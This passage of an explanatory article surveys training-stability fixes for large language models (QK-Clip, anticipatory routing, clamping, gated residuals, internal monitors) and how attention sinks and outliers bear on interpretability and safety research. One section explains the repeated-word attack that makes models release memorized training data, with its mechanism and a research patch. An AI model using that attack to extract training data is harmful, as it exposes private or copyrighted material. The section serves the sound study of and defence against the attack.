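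The largest model in the family has 550 billion parameters, and NVIDIA trained it on 20 trillion tokens. A second full run in bfloat16 would have been very expensive, so *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) instead reports three side branches, in which the team switched a copy of the model to bfloat16 and trained it for another 74 billion tokens. The table shows how much higher the 4-bit loss was than the loss of each branch.

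| Start of the branch | Gap over the first 5 billion tokens | Gap over the last 5 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion tokens | 0.27% | 0.33% |
| 10 trillion tokens | 0.28% | 0.34% |
| 16 trillion tokens | 0.25% | 0.03% |

These gaps probably understate how much 4-bit training raises the loss, because each branch started from weights already trained in 4-bit arithmetic on trillions of tokens. The gap in the last row is only 0.03% because training diverged after that checkpoint, and the loss of the bfloat16 branch rose in much the same way as that of the 4-bit run. Switching to bfloat16 did not stop the divergence, so rounding at that stage was not what kept the loss rising, although earlier 4-bit training could have left the weights vulnerable.

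## Monitoring trillion-parameter runs, 2025 and 2026

After the Nemotron 3 Ultra run diverged, NVIDIA's engineers looked for the cause and found that the router was overloading one expert in the first expert layer. They linked this imbalance to the instability. According to *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*, the expert received 4.8 times its fair share of tokens early in training and about 12 times by 12 trillion tokens. In the median layer, the busiest expert stayed near 1.2 times its fair share.

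Other developers now act on internal statistics during training. The clearest case is Kimi K2, a Moonshot model with just over a trillion parameters. Its training software checked every attention head after every step and shrank that head's weights if its logits had grown too large.

### How Muon computes an update

Moonshot needed this control because it had switched from AdamW to Muon, which sets all the singular values of each averaged gradient to about 1. Muon's update is therefore equally strong in every direction, including those where the gradient was weak.

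Computing singular values exactly would be slow, so Muon uses a method called Newton-Schulz, which needs only matrix multiplications. It scales the matrix X so that no singular value exceeds 1, then repeats

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

Each step turns a singular value σ into aσ + bσ³ + cσ⁵. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two models from DeepSeek, gives a version with ten steps. The first eight use a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315, which raise a singular value of 0.1 to 0.34 and then to 0.99. With these coefficients the value keeps moving between about 0.7 and 1.2, so the last two steps use 2, −1.5 and 0.5, which raise 0.7 to 0.97 and then to 1.00.

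Moonshot chose Muon because it reached a much lower loss than AdamW with the same model size, data and computation. But attention logits exploded more often with Muon.

### Kimi K2 and QK-Clip

*Kimi K2* (2025) describes a trial model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active for each token. When trained with plain Muon, the model quickly reached a maximum attention logit above 1,000. Moonshot considered this dangerous because logits of that size usually led to loss spikes and sometimes to divergence. This threshold was a tenth of the one Wortsman and colleagues had found in small models. The published curve shows the logits growing but doesn't show the run failing, so the remedy was a precaution.

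Moonshot rejected the two usual remedies, soft-capping and QK normalization. Soft-capping would have let the dot products between queries and keys keep growing. QK normalization needs the full keys, but the model's multi-head latent attention (MLA) works directly with compressed keys when it generates text.

QK-Clip shrinks the weights instead. After each Muon update, the software takes S, the largest logit that a head produced on the current batch, and computes

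γ = min(1, τ/S)

Here τ is the highest logit allowed, which Moonshot set to 100. If a head's largest logit is 400, γ is 0.25, and QK-Clip multiplies both the query weights and the key weights by √0.25, or 0.5. This halves the query and key vectors and quarters their dot product, so the same input would give a maximum logit of 100. A head whose largest logit is 60 has a γ of 1, so its weights don't change.

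In MLA, all heads share the part of each key that encodes the token's position, so shrinking it would also affect heads that didn't need clipping. QK-Clip therefore leaves that part unchanged and multiplies the matching part of the query by the full γ, which is 0.25 in the example.

Moonshot gave each head its own factor γ because it saw exploding logits in only a small share of the heads. If every head shared one γ based on the largest logit in the model, a single head with a maximum logit of 400 would cut a healthy head's maximum from 20 to 5.

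The method requires every head's maximum logit at every step. Huang and colleagues consider recovering these values too disruptive in a large run. Moonshot's algorithm takes them from the forward pass, where the attention program has already computed them, so the obstacle was evidently engineering effort.

Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. The maximum attention logit climbed rapidly to 100, where QK-Clip capped it. After about 30% of the training steps, it fell to a lower, stable range without any change to τ, and QK-Clip rarely if ever activated after that. In smaller-scale comparisons, QK-Clip did not harm the loss. But Moonshot did not train a full-size model without QK-Clip, so it is uncertain whether Kimi K2 would have had spikes without it.

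### Loss spikes in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek's engineers had to deal with training spikes after they occurred. The larger of their two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Returning to an earlier checkpoint helped only temporarily. The engineers found that spikes consistently coincided with outliers in the expert layers, and that routing seemed to make the outliers worse.

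*DeepSeek-V4* calls this a vicious cycle but doesn't describe each step. One possibility is that an expert with unusually large outputs distorts the input vectors of later routers. The next update would then change both the routers and the experts, and each change could amplify the other.

To break the cycle, the team developed anticipatory routing. At each step where it is used, the model processes the text with its current weights but chooses experts with weights from some steps earlier. The software fetches each batch in advance, computes the expert choices then, and stores them until the model trains on that batch. A sudden change in the router therefore cannot immediately affect the choice of experts.

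The extra forward pass adds about 20% to training time, so the system uses anticipatory routing only after it detects a loss spike. It then returns to a slightly earlier point in training, runs in this mode for a while and switches back to normal. Using the mode for 5% of a run would make the whole run only about 1% longer. The system triggers the mode based on the loss, rather than the outlier measurements that helped engineers design it, so it reacts later than QK-Clip does.

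DeepSeek used the other measure, clamping, throughout training. It limited the linear part of each SwiGLU unit to between −10 and 10, and the gate that multiplies it to at most 10. Their product therefore cannot exceed 100 in magnitude. Without the limits, two factors of 30 would give 900. The gate needs no lower limit because its activation function never falls below about −0.28.

Fishman and colleagues had traced the outliers in their 8-bit run to SwiGLU units whose two weight vectors had become aligned. Clamping limits such outliers whatever their cause. DeepSeek, which took the technique from OpenAI's gpt-oss, found that neither clamping nor anticipatory routing made the model worse. It acknowledged that why they work is still an open question, and it did not report how many spikes each prevented.

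Attention logits were easier to control. DeepSeek-V4 replaces MLA with a design in which all heads share one vector per token or group of tokens, used as both key and value. The model applies RMSNorm to this vector and to each head's query just before the dot product. With 512 entries per vector, the logits cannot exceed √512 (about 22.6) before any learned gain, so DeepSeek did not need QK-Clip.

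DeepSeek also widened the residual stream to four parallel streams, which each layer mixes with a small matrix. Earlier versions often became unstable when many layers were stacked. If each of the model's 61 layers lengthened the signal by 10%, the signal would grow 335-fold. DeepSeek requires every mixing matrix to have no negative entries and to have rows and columns that each sum to 1, so mixing cannot lengthen the signal. For the few parts of the model that AdamW still trains, DeepSeek set ε to 10⁻²⁰, far below the default of 10⁻⁸ that Molybog and colleagues had connected with loss spikes.

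### Keeping the experts balanced

Many mixture-of-experts models already have a simple automatic control in the router. Each expert has a bias, a number that the model adds to the expert's score when choosing experts. After every step, the software lowers the bias of experts that received too many tokens and raises the bias of those that received too few. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* collects several cases in which such controls were not enough:

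- In early runs of Trinity Large, the experts collapsed. Its developers made six changes at once and did not test which of them helped.
- In trial runs of Laguna M.1, collapse began at about 450 billion tokens and spread through the first three expert layers until training diverged.
- The developers of MiMo-V2.6 froze the router during reinforcement learning after one expert had reached 16 times its fair share.

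Kimi K3, which uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, balances the load across experts differently. Moonshot found that adjusting the bias by a fixed amount either was too slow or made the loads swing back and forth, so its software calculates each new bias directly from the distribution of router scores in the previous batch.

Large activations were also a problem in Kimi K3. Its experts work on compressed vectors, so the path through an expert contains nearly four matrix multiplications in a row. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports that activations on this path started to grow uncontrollably at full size. Moonshot added an RMSNorm before the matrix that expands the vectors again, and a new activation function, SiTU-GLU, with a soft limit on its values.

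According to study notes on *Kimi K3*, gradient norms also influenced Moonshot's choice of image component. Moonshot compared a component already trained by another model with one trained from scratch. The pre-trained component had persistently higher gradient norms and frequent spikes. The one trained from scratch did equally well on image tests, so Moonshot used it.

The Chinese company Meituan trained its 2025 model LongCat-Flash with a penalty on large values in the hidden states, the vectors that pass between layers. Huang and colleagues report that the developers also monitored the router by tracking how similar the experts' router weights were and how large the gradients from the balancing objective were compared with those from the prediction loss.

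Huang and colleagues doubt that similarity between experts' router weights is a good warning sign. Adding the same vector to every expert's weights makes them more similar but changes all the scores by the same amount, so the router still picks the same experts. Published models support this objection. The average similarity is about 0 in the larger gpt-oss model and 0.51 in a Qwen3.5 model, yet both routers spread their probabilities almost equally widely.

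### Stress tests for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next

Alibaba's Qwen team tried to make such controls unnecessary. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters plus 51 billion in lookup tables. The model is much smaller than Kimi K2, but the team tested its design for problems that might appear at larger sizes.

Following Wortsman and colleagues, the team trained a 25-billion-parameter model at learning rates well above the optimal rate. It also kept the rate constant, to imitate the long time a full run spends at its peak rate. It recorded the gradient norm, the largest activation in each layer and the number of loss spikes, which it defined as steps where the loss was more than 0.1 above the median loss of the surrounding steps.

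The main architectural change was a gated residual. Like DeepSeek-V4, the model has four parallel residual streams. Each layer normalizes them, multiplies every entry by a learned gate between 0 and 1, and averages the results. This extends GatedNorm, which Qwen researchers had developed to do the rescaling that models otherwise do with outliers.

| Learning rate, relative to the best | Training setup | Loss spikes per 10,000 steps |
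|---|---|---|
| 2 times | AdamW, older design | 4.3 |
| 2 times | Muon, with or without the gated residual | 0.2 |
| 3 times | AdamW, no gate after normalization | 32.0 |
| 3 times | AdamW, gate after normalization | 3.2 |
| 4 times | AdamW, older design | 183 |
| 4 times | Muon with the gated residual | 0 |

The two runs at three times the best learning rate differ only in the gate, so they are the best evidence that gating itself prevents spikes. The gate also reduced the largest activations below those of an ungated model trained at the normal learning rate.

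However, at twice the best learning rate, the Muon runs had far fewer spikes than the AdamW run, despite larger maximum activations and higher typical gradient norms. A threshold for either statistic that works for one optimizer may therefore be wrong for another.

The full training run of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had no loss spikes, and the team used neither QK-Clip nor SwiGLU clamping. In a comparison over the first 276 billion tokens, the gated residual cut the 99.9th percentile of the gradient norm from 0.298 to 0.071.

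Developers still disagree about whether to train the router with Muon. The Qwen team found that Muon made the router unstable early in training, so they kept AdamW there. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* reports the opposite in much smaller models, where using AdamW for only the router made the expert loads shift more during warm-up and slightly raised the loss. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 appear to use Muon for their routers.

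### Warnings before the loss rises

Huang and colleagues looked for statistics that could reveal a fault before the loss does, by working out where a particular fault leaves a lasting trace and measuring that. They tested two such monitors, one for attention and one for the router, on a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion parameters.

The attention monitor checks for rounding errors that consistently push the weights in the same direction. Random errors partly cancel, so their sum over n steps grows only as √n, while the sum of consistent errors grows as n. A consistent error one hundredth the size of the random errors adds up to the same total after 10,000 steps, and to ten times the random total after a million. The consistent errors affect only a few directions, so the changes to the weights gradually concentrate in those directions.

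To measure this concentration, Huang and colleagues take the change over the last 500 steps in the product of a head's query and key matrices. From its singular values σᵢ they compute an effective number of directions:

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σ σⱼ²

Four equal singular values give 4, while values of 3, 1, 1 and 1 give about 2.3. The calculation uses only the weights, so it does not interfere with the attention program.

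The researchers then made the backward pass of attention less accurate by removing fraction bits from some of its numbers. In the most severe case, they removed all the fraction bits, which turned each of those numbers into a power of two. By step 15,000, the effective number of directions was about 13% lower than in a healthy run. The model's score on a language test was still improving at that point, and the loss didn't start rising until about 4,000 steps later.

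The raw weights were a much weaker signal. At step 15,000, the equivalent measure for the weights was only 3% below the healthy run's, because the weights mostly reflect earlier training. The size of the recent updates was also nearly normal, at 104% of the healthy level.

A milder fault, which left one fraction bit, made the loss rise at about step 36,000. A thousand steps earlier, the attention monitor's value was 25.8% below normal.

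The router monitor measures the entropy of the router's probabilities over the experts for each token. With 128 experts, the maximum is ln 128, or about 4.85 nats. High learning rates and small batches tended to lower the entropy. When Huang and colleagues damaged attention, router entropy initially changed by less than 0.6%, so comparing the two monitors can help engineers find the faulty part.

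The study sets no alarm threshold and gives no false-alarm rate, but its results suggest false alarms could be common. With two fraction bits left, the attention monitor was 9.9% below normal at step 35,000, although the researchers reported no rise in the loss. In several other runs, router entropy fell early in training and then recovered. The finished DeepSeek-V4-Flash model has a router entropy of about 49% of the maximum, compared with 78% to 94% in the other models measured.

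The attention monitor also requires a healthy run for comparison, because a healthy model's updates can be concentrated in a few directions too. No developer would train a second trillion-parameter model just as a baseline, so engineers would have to estimate the normal range from smaller models or from earlier in the same run.

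## What the same findings have done for interpretability and safety, 2023 to 2026

Engineers watch internal statistics to keep training stable, but interpretability researchers usually study a model after training. For them, attention sinks, massive activations and outlier dimensions are mainly a source of error, because a few extreme values can dominate almost any calculation on a model's activations. Knowing about these values has helped researchers correct their tools and explain a security flaw.

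### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that splits a model's activations into parts that people may be able to interpret. Researchers train it to rebuild each activation vector x from a few directions dᵢ, which it picks from a learned list of thousands:

x̂ = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ

Most of the coefficients zᵢ are zero. Researchers call each direction a feature and hope that it matches one concept, such as French text. Training minimizes the squared error |x − x̂|², so long vectors count for more than short ones.

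Massive activations make the first token's vector extremely long. In Llama-2-7B, the squares of its two largest entries add up to about 8.8 million. If all 4,096 entries of another token's vector had the median size of 0.2, their squares would add up to only 164. Reconstructing the first vector with a 1% error in its length would then add about 880 to the squared error, over five times as much as reconstructing the second vector as all zeros.

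One remedy is to leave such tokens out. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which presents autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, excludes padding and the markers at the beginning and end of a text. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) describes the same exclusion. Excluding these tokens loses little information, because the first token's vector is nearly the same in every text, but it misses sinks that form on periods or line breaks. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) instead rescales every vector to length 1, so no token can dominate the error.

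Vector length also affects which features an autoencoder picks. The usual score for a feature is the dot product w·x, which grows with the length of x. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, object that the model itself largely ignores this length, because each layer normalizes its input. When they swapped the directions of two tokens' vectors, the model's predictions changed 219 times as much as when they swapped the lengths. They therefore changed the score to

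eᵇ · |x|ᵃ · cos(x, w) + a constant for each feature

and let training choose a and b. With a = 1, the score grows with length as usual, and with a = 0 it ignores length.

Suppose one token's vector has length 400 and a cosine similarity of 0.1 with some feature, while another has length 60 and a similarity of 0.5 with a different feature. Ignoring constants, with a = 1 the poor match scores 40 and the good match 30. With a = 0.26, the value learned in training, the poor match scores 0.47 and the good match 1.45. The ranking matters because the autoencoder keeps only the highest scores in a batch, an average of 80 per token.

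Naihin and Stambler compared the two scores on Qwen3-8B, using autoencoders with 65,536 features each. Both autoencoders reconstructed the activations equally well, but the single best feature classified texts more accurately with the new score, averaging 80.8% across eight tasks versus 66.7% with the usual one. Of the 64,450 active features in the standard autoencoder, 55,789 had no counterpart in the new one. These features responded mostly to vector length, with 86% of their activations falling on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors.

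The new score also made it easier to remove a concept from the model without damaging other abilities. When Naihin and Stambler switched off a large set of features related to one concept, the intended effect was 21.8 times the side effects, compared with 1.4 times for the standard autoencoder.

The improvement was only 3.4 points on Gemma-2-2B, and it disappeared in the deep layers of models that use LayerNorm. The standard autoencoder was also better at recognizing sentiment. A language model that judged individual features rated about 20% of them interpretable in both autoencoders. The study concerns long vectors in general, so it does not show how much of the problem comes from sinks.

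### Similarity measures, probes and steering vectors

Timkey and van Schijndel showed in 2021 that one coordinate can dominate the cosine similarity between tokens. A linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, has a similar weakness. The largest coordinate in XLNet's final layer averaged 180. If a probe weighted all coordinates equally, a 1% change in that coordinate would move the probe's output more than a change of two standard deviations in an ordinary coordinate. Rescaling each coordinate, which Timkey and van Schijndel recommended for measuring similarity, also helps with probes.

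Outliers can also distort a steering vector, which researchers add to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. A common way to compute one is to average the activations over texts that have a trait such as politeness, then subtract the average over texts that lack it. Suppose 1% of the tokens in the polite texts are sinks with a value of 2,557 at one coordinate (the average for such sinks in Llama-2-7B), and the other texts have no sinks. The steering vector then has a value of about 26 at that coordinate, far more than at ordinary ones, so the vector mostly reflects how often sinks occurred.

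This arithmetic shows a risk but doesn't measure how often it causes trouble in practice. Naihin and Stambler's new score helped the autoencoder find better features, but they found that steering with features from either autoencoder changed the model's predictions by about the same amount.

### Attention heads that look important

An attention head's strongest pattern is often a sink, so an attention map can make an idle head look important. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) sorted the heads of three open models by their strongest attention pattern. By the end of training, that pattern was a first-token sink in 58% of heads in Pythia 1B, 76% in OLMoE 1B-7B and 81% in OLMo 1B.

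Xu looked for induction heads, which had inspired H3. The test used random tokens in which a pair AB appeared once and A appeared again at the end, so the correct prediction was B. Xu screened every head for this pattern at up to ten points in training, regardless of what else the head did, then removed groups of heads to see whether accuracy fell.

The heads responsible for induction changed during training. In each of the three models, about a third of the heads in either the first or the final set of induction heads were in both. Three early induction heads in Pythia later became attention sinks. Removing them lowered accuracy by 10.2 points when induction first appeared, but made no clear difference at the end of training (a rise of 0.3 points). In all three models, heads that became sinks remained sinks.

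A head can also lose the induction pattern and remain useful. One head in OLMoE switched to finding earlier copies of the current token, which is the first half of the same task. The screen for induction no longer detected the head, but removing it still lowered performance by 3.1 points. Xu therefore warns that the screen misses part of the circuit.

Each model was trained only once, and test accuracy was just 4% to 5% at the end of training, so small differences are uncertain. Still, the result suggests that if a safety monitor depends on particular heads, developers should check it again after training the model further.

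### Why models derail on repeated words

The clearest safety benefit concerns a failure that can occur when a user asks a language model to repeat one word many times. The model may drift into unrelated text, which researchers found in 2023 could include memorized training data. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) traced this failure to the mechanism that creates attention sinks.

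In Llama-2, the first token stands out because its value vector passes through the first attention layer unmixed, while later tokens get an average of value vectors. When a token is repeated, its copies have identical value vectors, so averaging them gives the same vector. As the repetition gets longer, the text before it receives a smaller share of the attention, and the output at a repeated token becomes almost the same as if that token had come first. The repeated tokens then develop massive activations and attract attention as false sinks.

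Only one or two neurons in an early feed-forward layer produce most of the effect. Yona and colleagues wrote a patch that holds one of them at its ordinary value for every token after the first, so the real sink stays in place. In three models, the patch changed scores on five standard tests by −1.83 to +0.97 points.

They also found that some inputs without exact repetition trigger the same mechanism, so a filter for repeated words would not be enough. They did not explain how false sinks lead a model to release memorized text, or measure how often it happens. Some words never produced the effect. A model with gated attention, which has much weaker sinks, might not have this flaw, but that would need testing.

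### Massive activations and adversarial robustness

An adversarial attack makes small changes to an input, chosen to make a model give a wrong answer. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) argued that very large activations protect models against such changes.

Their argument starts with a single unit that outputs w·x + b if this is positive and zero otherwise. The unit switches on or off at the boundary where w·x + b = 0, and the distance from x to that boundary is

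|w·x + b| / |w|

With w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = 0, the point (0.5, 0.1) is 0.38 from the boundary. If the point's first entry grows to 50, the distance grows to about 30, and a small change to the input can no longer switch the unit. If none of a network's units switch, the network responds linearly to small changes in its input.

To test this, Fahradyan and colleagues zeroed the largest activations in three trained models and compared the result with zeroing the same number of randomly chosen activations. They attacked the vision transformer by altering its input images and the two language models by altering their token vectors.

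| Model | Activations set to zero | Accuracy without attack | Predictions unchanged by attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer | None | 71.9% | 39.8% |
| | 4 largest | 59.4% | 21.9% |
| | 4 random | 71.7% | 38.8% |
| Small GPT, trained on Shakespeare | None | 63.5% | 59.4% |
| | 4 largest | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| | 4 random | 63.7% | 57.3% |
| Pythia 160M | None | 41.2% | 6.6% |
| | 4 largest (6 in this model) | 21.1% | 1.0% |
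| | 6 random | 40.6% | 6.1% |

The effect on the small GPT is very large, but accuracy without an attack also fell sharply, and a damaged model may be easier to disturb. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that setting massive activations to their average, rather than to zero, left performance intact. Repeating the attack on a model altered that way would help show how much of the effect comes from the damage.

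The team also followed models through training. In Pythia 1.4B, robustness and the largest activations rose at about the same time, which fits the theory but does not show that one caused the other. The large values in the GPT and Pythia models occurred at every token, so they resemble outlier dimensions more than massive activations at a sink.

The mathematical argument leaves out attention and normalization. Normalization limits how far a large activation can move a vector from a boundary. But it also shrinks small changes to the other coordinates, which could also protect the model. The attacks on language models altered token vectors directly, which a user typing text cannot do. The study is therefore a reason to test models without outliers for robustness, but weak evidence that they would be less safe.

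### Are models without sinks and outliers easier to interpret?

The best evidence that they are comes from image models, where registers cleaned up DINOv2's attention maps and made it better at finding objects.

For language models, the answer may depend on the tool. With gated attention, fewer heads have a large sink, but an attention map still leaves out the gate. The gates averaged 0.116 in Qwen's experiments, so a token with 90% of a head's attention might contribute only about a tenth of its value vector. Researchers would have to multiply the attention weights by the gates to see which tokens matter.

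Sinks can also be part of a mechanism that people understand. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). The parts of these models needed for a simple task were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same loss. One task was to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One head averaged a signal for open brackets over the text, and a second head compared the result with a sink.

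The sink works as a threshold. If its logit is 10 and a real token's logit is 5, the real token gets 0.7% of the attention weight and the head contributes almost nothing. If deeper nesting raises the real token's logit to 15, that token gets 99.3%, and the head signals that the model should close two brackets. Gao and colleagues also explained how a model without sinks closes quotation marks, so a circuit can be readable without sinks. The two circuits perform different tasks, so they can't be compared directly.

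Removing outliers could make individual coordinates harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues use high kurtosis as a sign that few coordinates are active at once, which they associate with clearer features, and OrthoAdam and similar methods lower it. This should matter less for sparse autoencoders, because they learn directions rather than relying on individual coordinates, and a few huge values would no longer distort their error. A fair test would be to train two models that differ only in their gates or optimizer, then compare autoencoders trained on each.

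### Safety uses and engineering uses

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 210 studies of attention sinks and sorts their applications into nine areas. Two of these are interpretability, and safety and robustness. Most of the others concern building or running models, including pre-training, fine-tuning, efficient inference and long texts. Reducing hallucinations could belong to either group. Because the areas differ in size, the number of areas is only a rough guide to how much work serves each purpose.

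The difference in scale is clearer. Developers have put gates or learned sink logits into many open models, including one with 2.8 trillion parameters, and measured their effects on loss, stability and memory. Yona and colleagues tested their patch on models with about 7 billion parameters, Naihin and Stambler used models with up to 8 billion, and the largest model in the robustness study had 1.4 billion.

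The safety benefits are also less direct. A gate improves a model as soon as developers train with it, whereas a better autoencoder makes a model safer only if someone uses it to find a problem and then fixes it. These benefits could grow if developers begin to rely on monitors that inspect activations, as Lindsey's team at Anthropic wants, because outliers can distort those monitors too.

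## Who made the discoveries, and would the fixes have come without them?

Developers have so far gained more from these findings than safety researchers have. The gains count as spillover only if they came from research meant to explain models or make them safe. To judge that, we need to know who first measured each problem, what they were working on, and whether they understood the problem before they had a fix. It also matters whether engineers would soon have found the same fix anyway.

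### The origins of ten fixes

The last two columns of the table show whether each fix counts as interpretability under the broad definition (any use of a model's internals to predict or describe its behaviour) and the narrow one (an explanation of what the network computes).

| Fix | Who first measured the problem | Setting | Which came first | Broad | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QK normalization | Gilmer and others at Google | Training team | Fix (2020) | Yes, at Google | No |
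| z-loss | The PaLM team | Training team | Measurement; a fuller explanation came in 2026 | Yes | No |
| Smaller embedding gradients | Zeng and colleagues | Training team | Fix, in an image model | Yes | No |
| σReparam | Zhai and colleagues | Analysis of training at Apple | Diagnosis | Yes | No |
| Clipped softmax and Qualcomm's gate | Clark and colleagues (idle heads), Bondarenko and colleagues (outliers) | Academic analysis, then compression | Diagnosis | Yes | Yes |
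| Qwen's gate | Qiu and colleagues, in their own models | Training team | Fix | Only the explanation | Partly |
| Registers | Darcet and colleagues | Analysis of image features | Diagnosis | Yes | Yes |
| Outlier-free optimizers | Luo and colleagues, Kovaleva and colleagues (outliers), Elhage and colleagues (Adam) | Academic analysis, then safety-motivated interpretability | Diagnosis, but Muon already existed | Yes | Arguable |
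| Smooth-SwiGLU | Fishman and colleagues | Training team | Diagnosis | Yes | No |
| QK-Clip | Moonshot | Training team | Diagnosis | Yes | No |

Training teams made the measurements in six of the ten rows, usually because a run had failed or looked likely to. Research motivated by AI safety appears in only one row, where it explained an outlier problem that others had already measured. Nine fixes meet the broad definition, mainly because it is so broad. Only clipped softmax (with Qualcomm's gate) and registers clearly meet the narrow one, because their designers worked out what idle heads or background patches were doing before changing the model.

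A list like this probably exaggerates the importance of measurement, because it includes fixes with a documented link to internal statistics and leaves out simpler ones, such as lowering the learning rate, lengthening the warm-up or skipping a batch, which engineers can find by trial and error. Papers can also make research look tidier than it was, since a team that tries ten changes and then explains the one that worked may still present the explanation first. Qiu and colleagues were unusually open about having compared variants before they looked at attention sinks.

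### Three citation trails

Citations help to show whether interpretability contributed to a fix, but many are only courtesies. A paper uses an earlier finding if the finding supplies a step in the paper's argument or design, and only mentions it if the design would have been the same without it.

Interpretability research plays almost no part in the published history of QK normalization. The 2020 translation paper did no more than mention the BERT study by Clark and colleagues. Google's version goes back to Gilmer's group, whose work Wortsman and colleagues describe in a footnote as "currently unpublished investigations". Nobody outside Google can check what those researchers had read, but the published reasoning starts from a diverging run and its logits. Marin adopted QK normalization in 2025 because Google DeepMind and the OLMo team had reported that it prevented loss spikes.

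**Outlier-free optimizers.** This work moved from compression research to safety research and back. Elhage and colleagues started from the results and code that Dettmers had released. They chose to ask why the outliers line up with individual coordinates, a less obvious question for interpretability than what the outliers represent. They tentatively blamed Adam and proposed no new way to train models.

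Later papers differ in how much they owe to this work. Kaul and colleagues only mentioned it, while He and colleagues engaged with its argument. Park and colleagues took from it their aim of removing privileged bases. McClendon and colleagues credit the study by Ahmadian and colleagues instead, but the reference list in Park's paper suggests that Anthropic's work was the source.

The idea of a privileged basis probably made a difference to Park's result. Muon alone hardly reduced the outliers, so a team that adopted it for its speed would not have produced an outlier-free model by accident. Removing the outliers also required dealing with the embedding layer and the separate normalization gains, and the idea of a privileged basis gives a reason to look at both.

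Interpretability research contributed to gated attention early on, but its role later diminished. Clark's no-op explanation from 2019 was part of the reasoning that led to Qualcomm's gate in 2023. It gave Bondarenko and colleagues the goal of redesigning attention so that a head could do nothing without producing an outlier.

Clark had much less influence on Qwen's gate, because the team found it by comparing variants. The team's explanation of outliers came too late to shape the gate, but it influenced GatedNorm, which was an attempt to serve the same function as the outliers in another way.

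### What trial and error has found

The opposing view is that engineers don't need internal activation statistics, because they can change something, train the model again and keep the change if the loss improves.

The NanoGPT speedruns are a public test of that view. Contestants try to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. According to the forum post *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record had reached about 3 minutes by January 2025 and stayed near that until July. By then the code already included QK normalization, Muon, squared ReLU and an 8-bit final layer. Three months later the record was 2 minutes and 20 seconds, and many of the newest improvements had not appeared outside the project's code.

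A contest like this shows that a change is useful, but not always where it came from. The speedrunners selected QK normalization rather than discovered it, since it was already well known. Muon is better evidence for trial and error, because Keller Jordan and others developed it while competing for speedrun records in 2024. According to the post, some of the later improvements will not carry over to larger models.

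Evolutionary search leaves less to human judgment. In *Primer* (2021), So and colleagues at Google had a program make random changes to a transformer's code, train each variant with limited compute and use the best ones as parents for the next round. Much of the improvement came from two of the changes it found, squared ReLU and a small convolution that mixes the queries, keys and values of neighbouring tokens. The speedrunners later used squared ReLU, as did NVIDIA in its 12-billion-parameter 4-bit model.

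This search could find that squaring helps without any explanation of why. It would have penalized very large activations only if they hurt the loss during a short run. Squaring can produce such activations, and the search could not have shown whether low-precision training would work with them.

The closest link to attention logits comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who in 2026 let an AI coding agent improve the training code of a small language model. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, it trained 11% faster. According to the newsletter *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*, the agent changed the code, ran a test, and kept or undid the change based on a single score, a procedure Karpathy called autoresearch. On the larger model, the time needed to match GPT-2 fell from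 2.02 hours to 1.80.

One of the improvements was to QK normalization itself. Karpathy's version had no learned parameters and no multiplier after the normalization, so attention was too diffuse. For example, with 128 entries per query and key, the largest possible logit is 11.3. A relevant token with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the query has a logit of about 5.7. If 1,000 irrelevant tokens have logits of zero, the relevant token gets only 22% of the attention. Multiplying all the logits by 1.5 raises its share to 83%.

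Henry and colleagues had included a learned multiplier for this reason in 2020. An expert still left it out in 2026, and an agent that only had to track a score added it. This is a strong example of trial and error replacing an explanation. The search was practical because the experiments were short, with 700 in 48 hours, or about four minutes each if they ran one after another.

In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy puts the price of a machine with eight H100 chips at about $24 an hour. If the agent had used one such machine throughout, the search would have cost about $1,150 in computing time, or $1.65 per experiment. If each of the 700 experiments had cost as much as DeepSeek-V3's full training run, the total would have been $3.9 billion.

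Training the largest version of GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and Karpathy's code now trains a better model for $73. Researchers can therefore afford to use brute force to study faults that once appeared only in models of that class. This doesn't help much at the frontier, where developers tend to spend the savings on larger runs.

### Faults that a short test cannot show

Muon shows the limits of searching on small models. It performed well in runs of a few minutes but caused a problem at a much larger scale. *QK Clip*, a blog post by a developer of that method, describes exploding maximum logits as a new "roadblock" that appeared when the team tried to use Muon for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. The team then based QK-Clip on the maximum logit, the statistic that was growing.

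Other faults take a long time to appear. Fishman and colleagues saw nothing wrong with their 8-bit run for about 200 billion tokens. An agent that scored each change after four minutes would have approved the same recipe. It could test each change for longer, but it would then run proportionally fewer experiments on the same budget.

QK-Clip and Smooth-SwiGLU also need internal statistics to run, because both calculate their corrections from a measured maximum. Trial and error could show that such corrections help, but it couldn't replace the measurement. That the measurements are necessary for these fixes doesn't make them interpretability in the narrow sense.

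### Marin's accidental experiment

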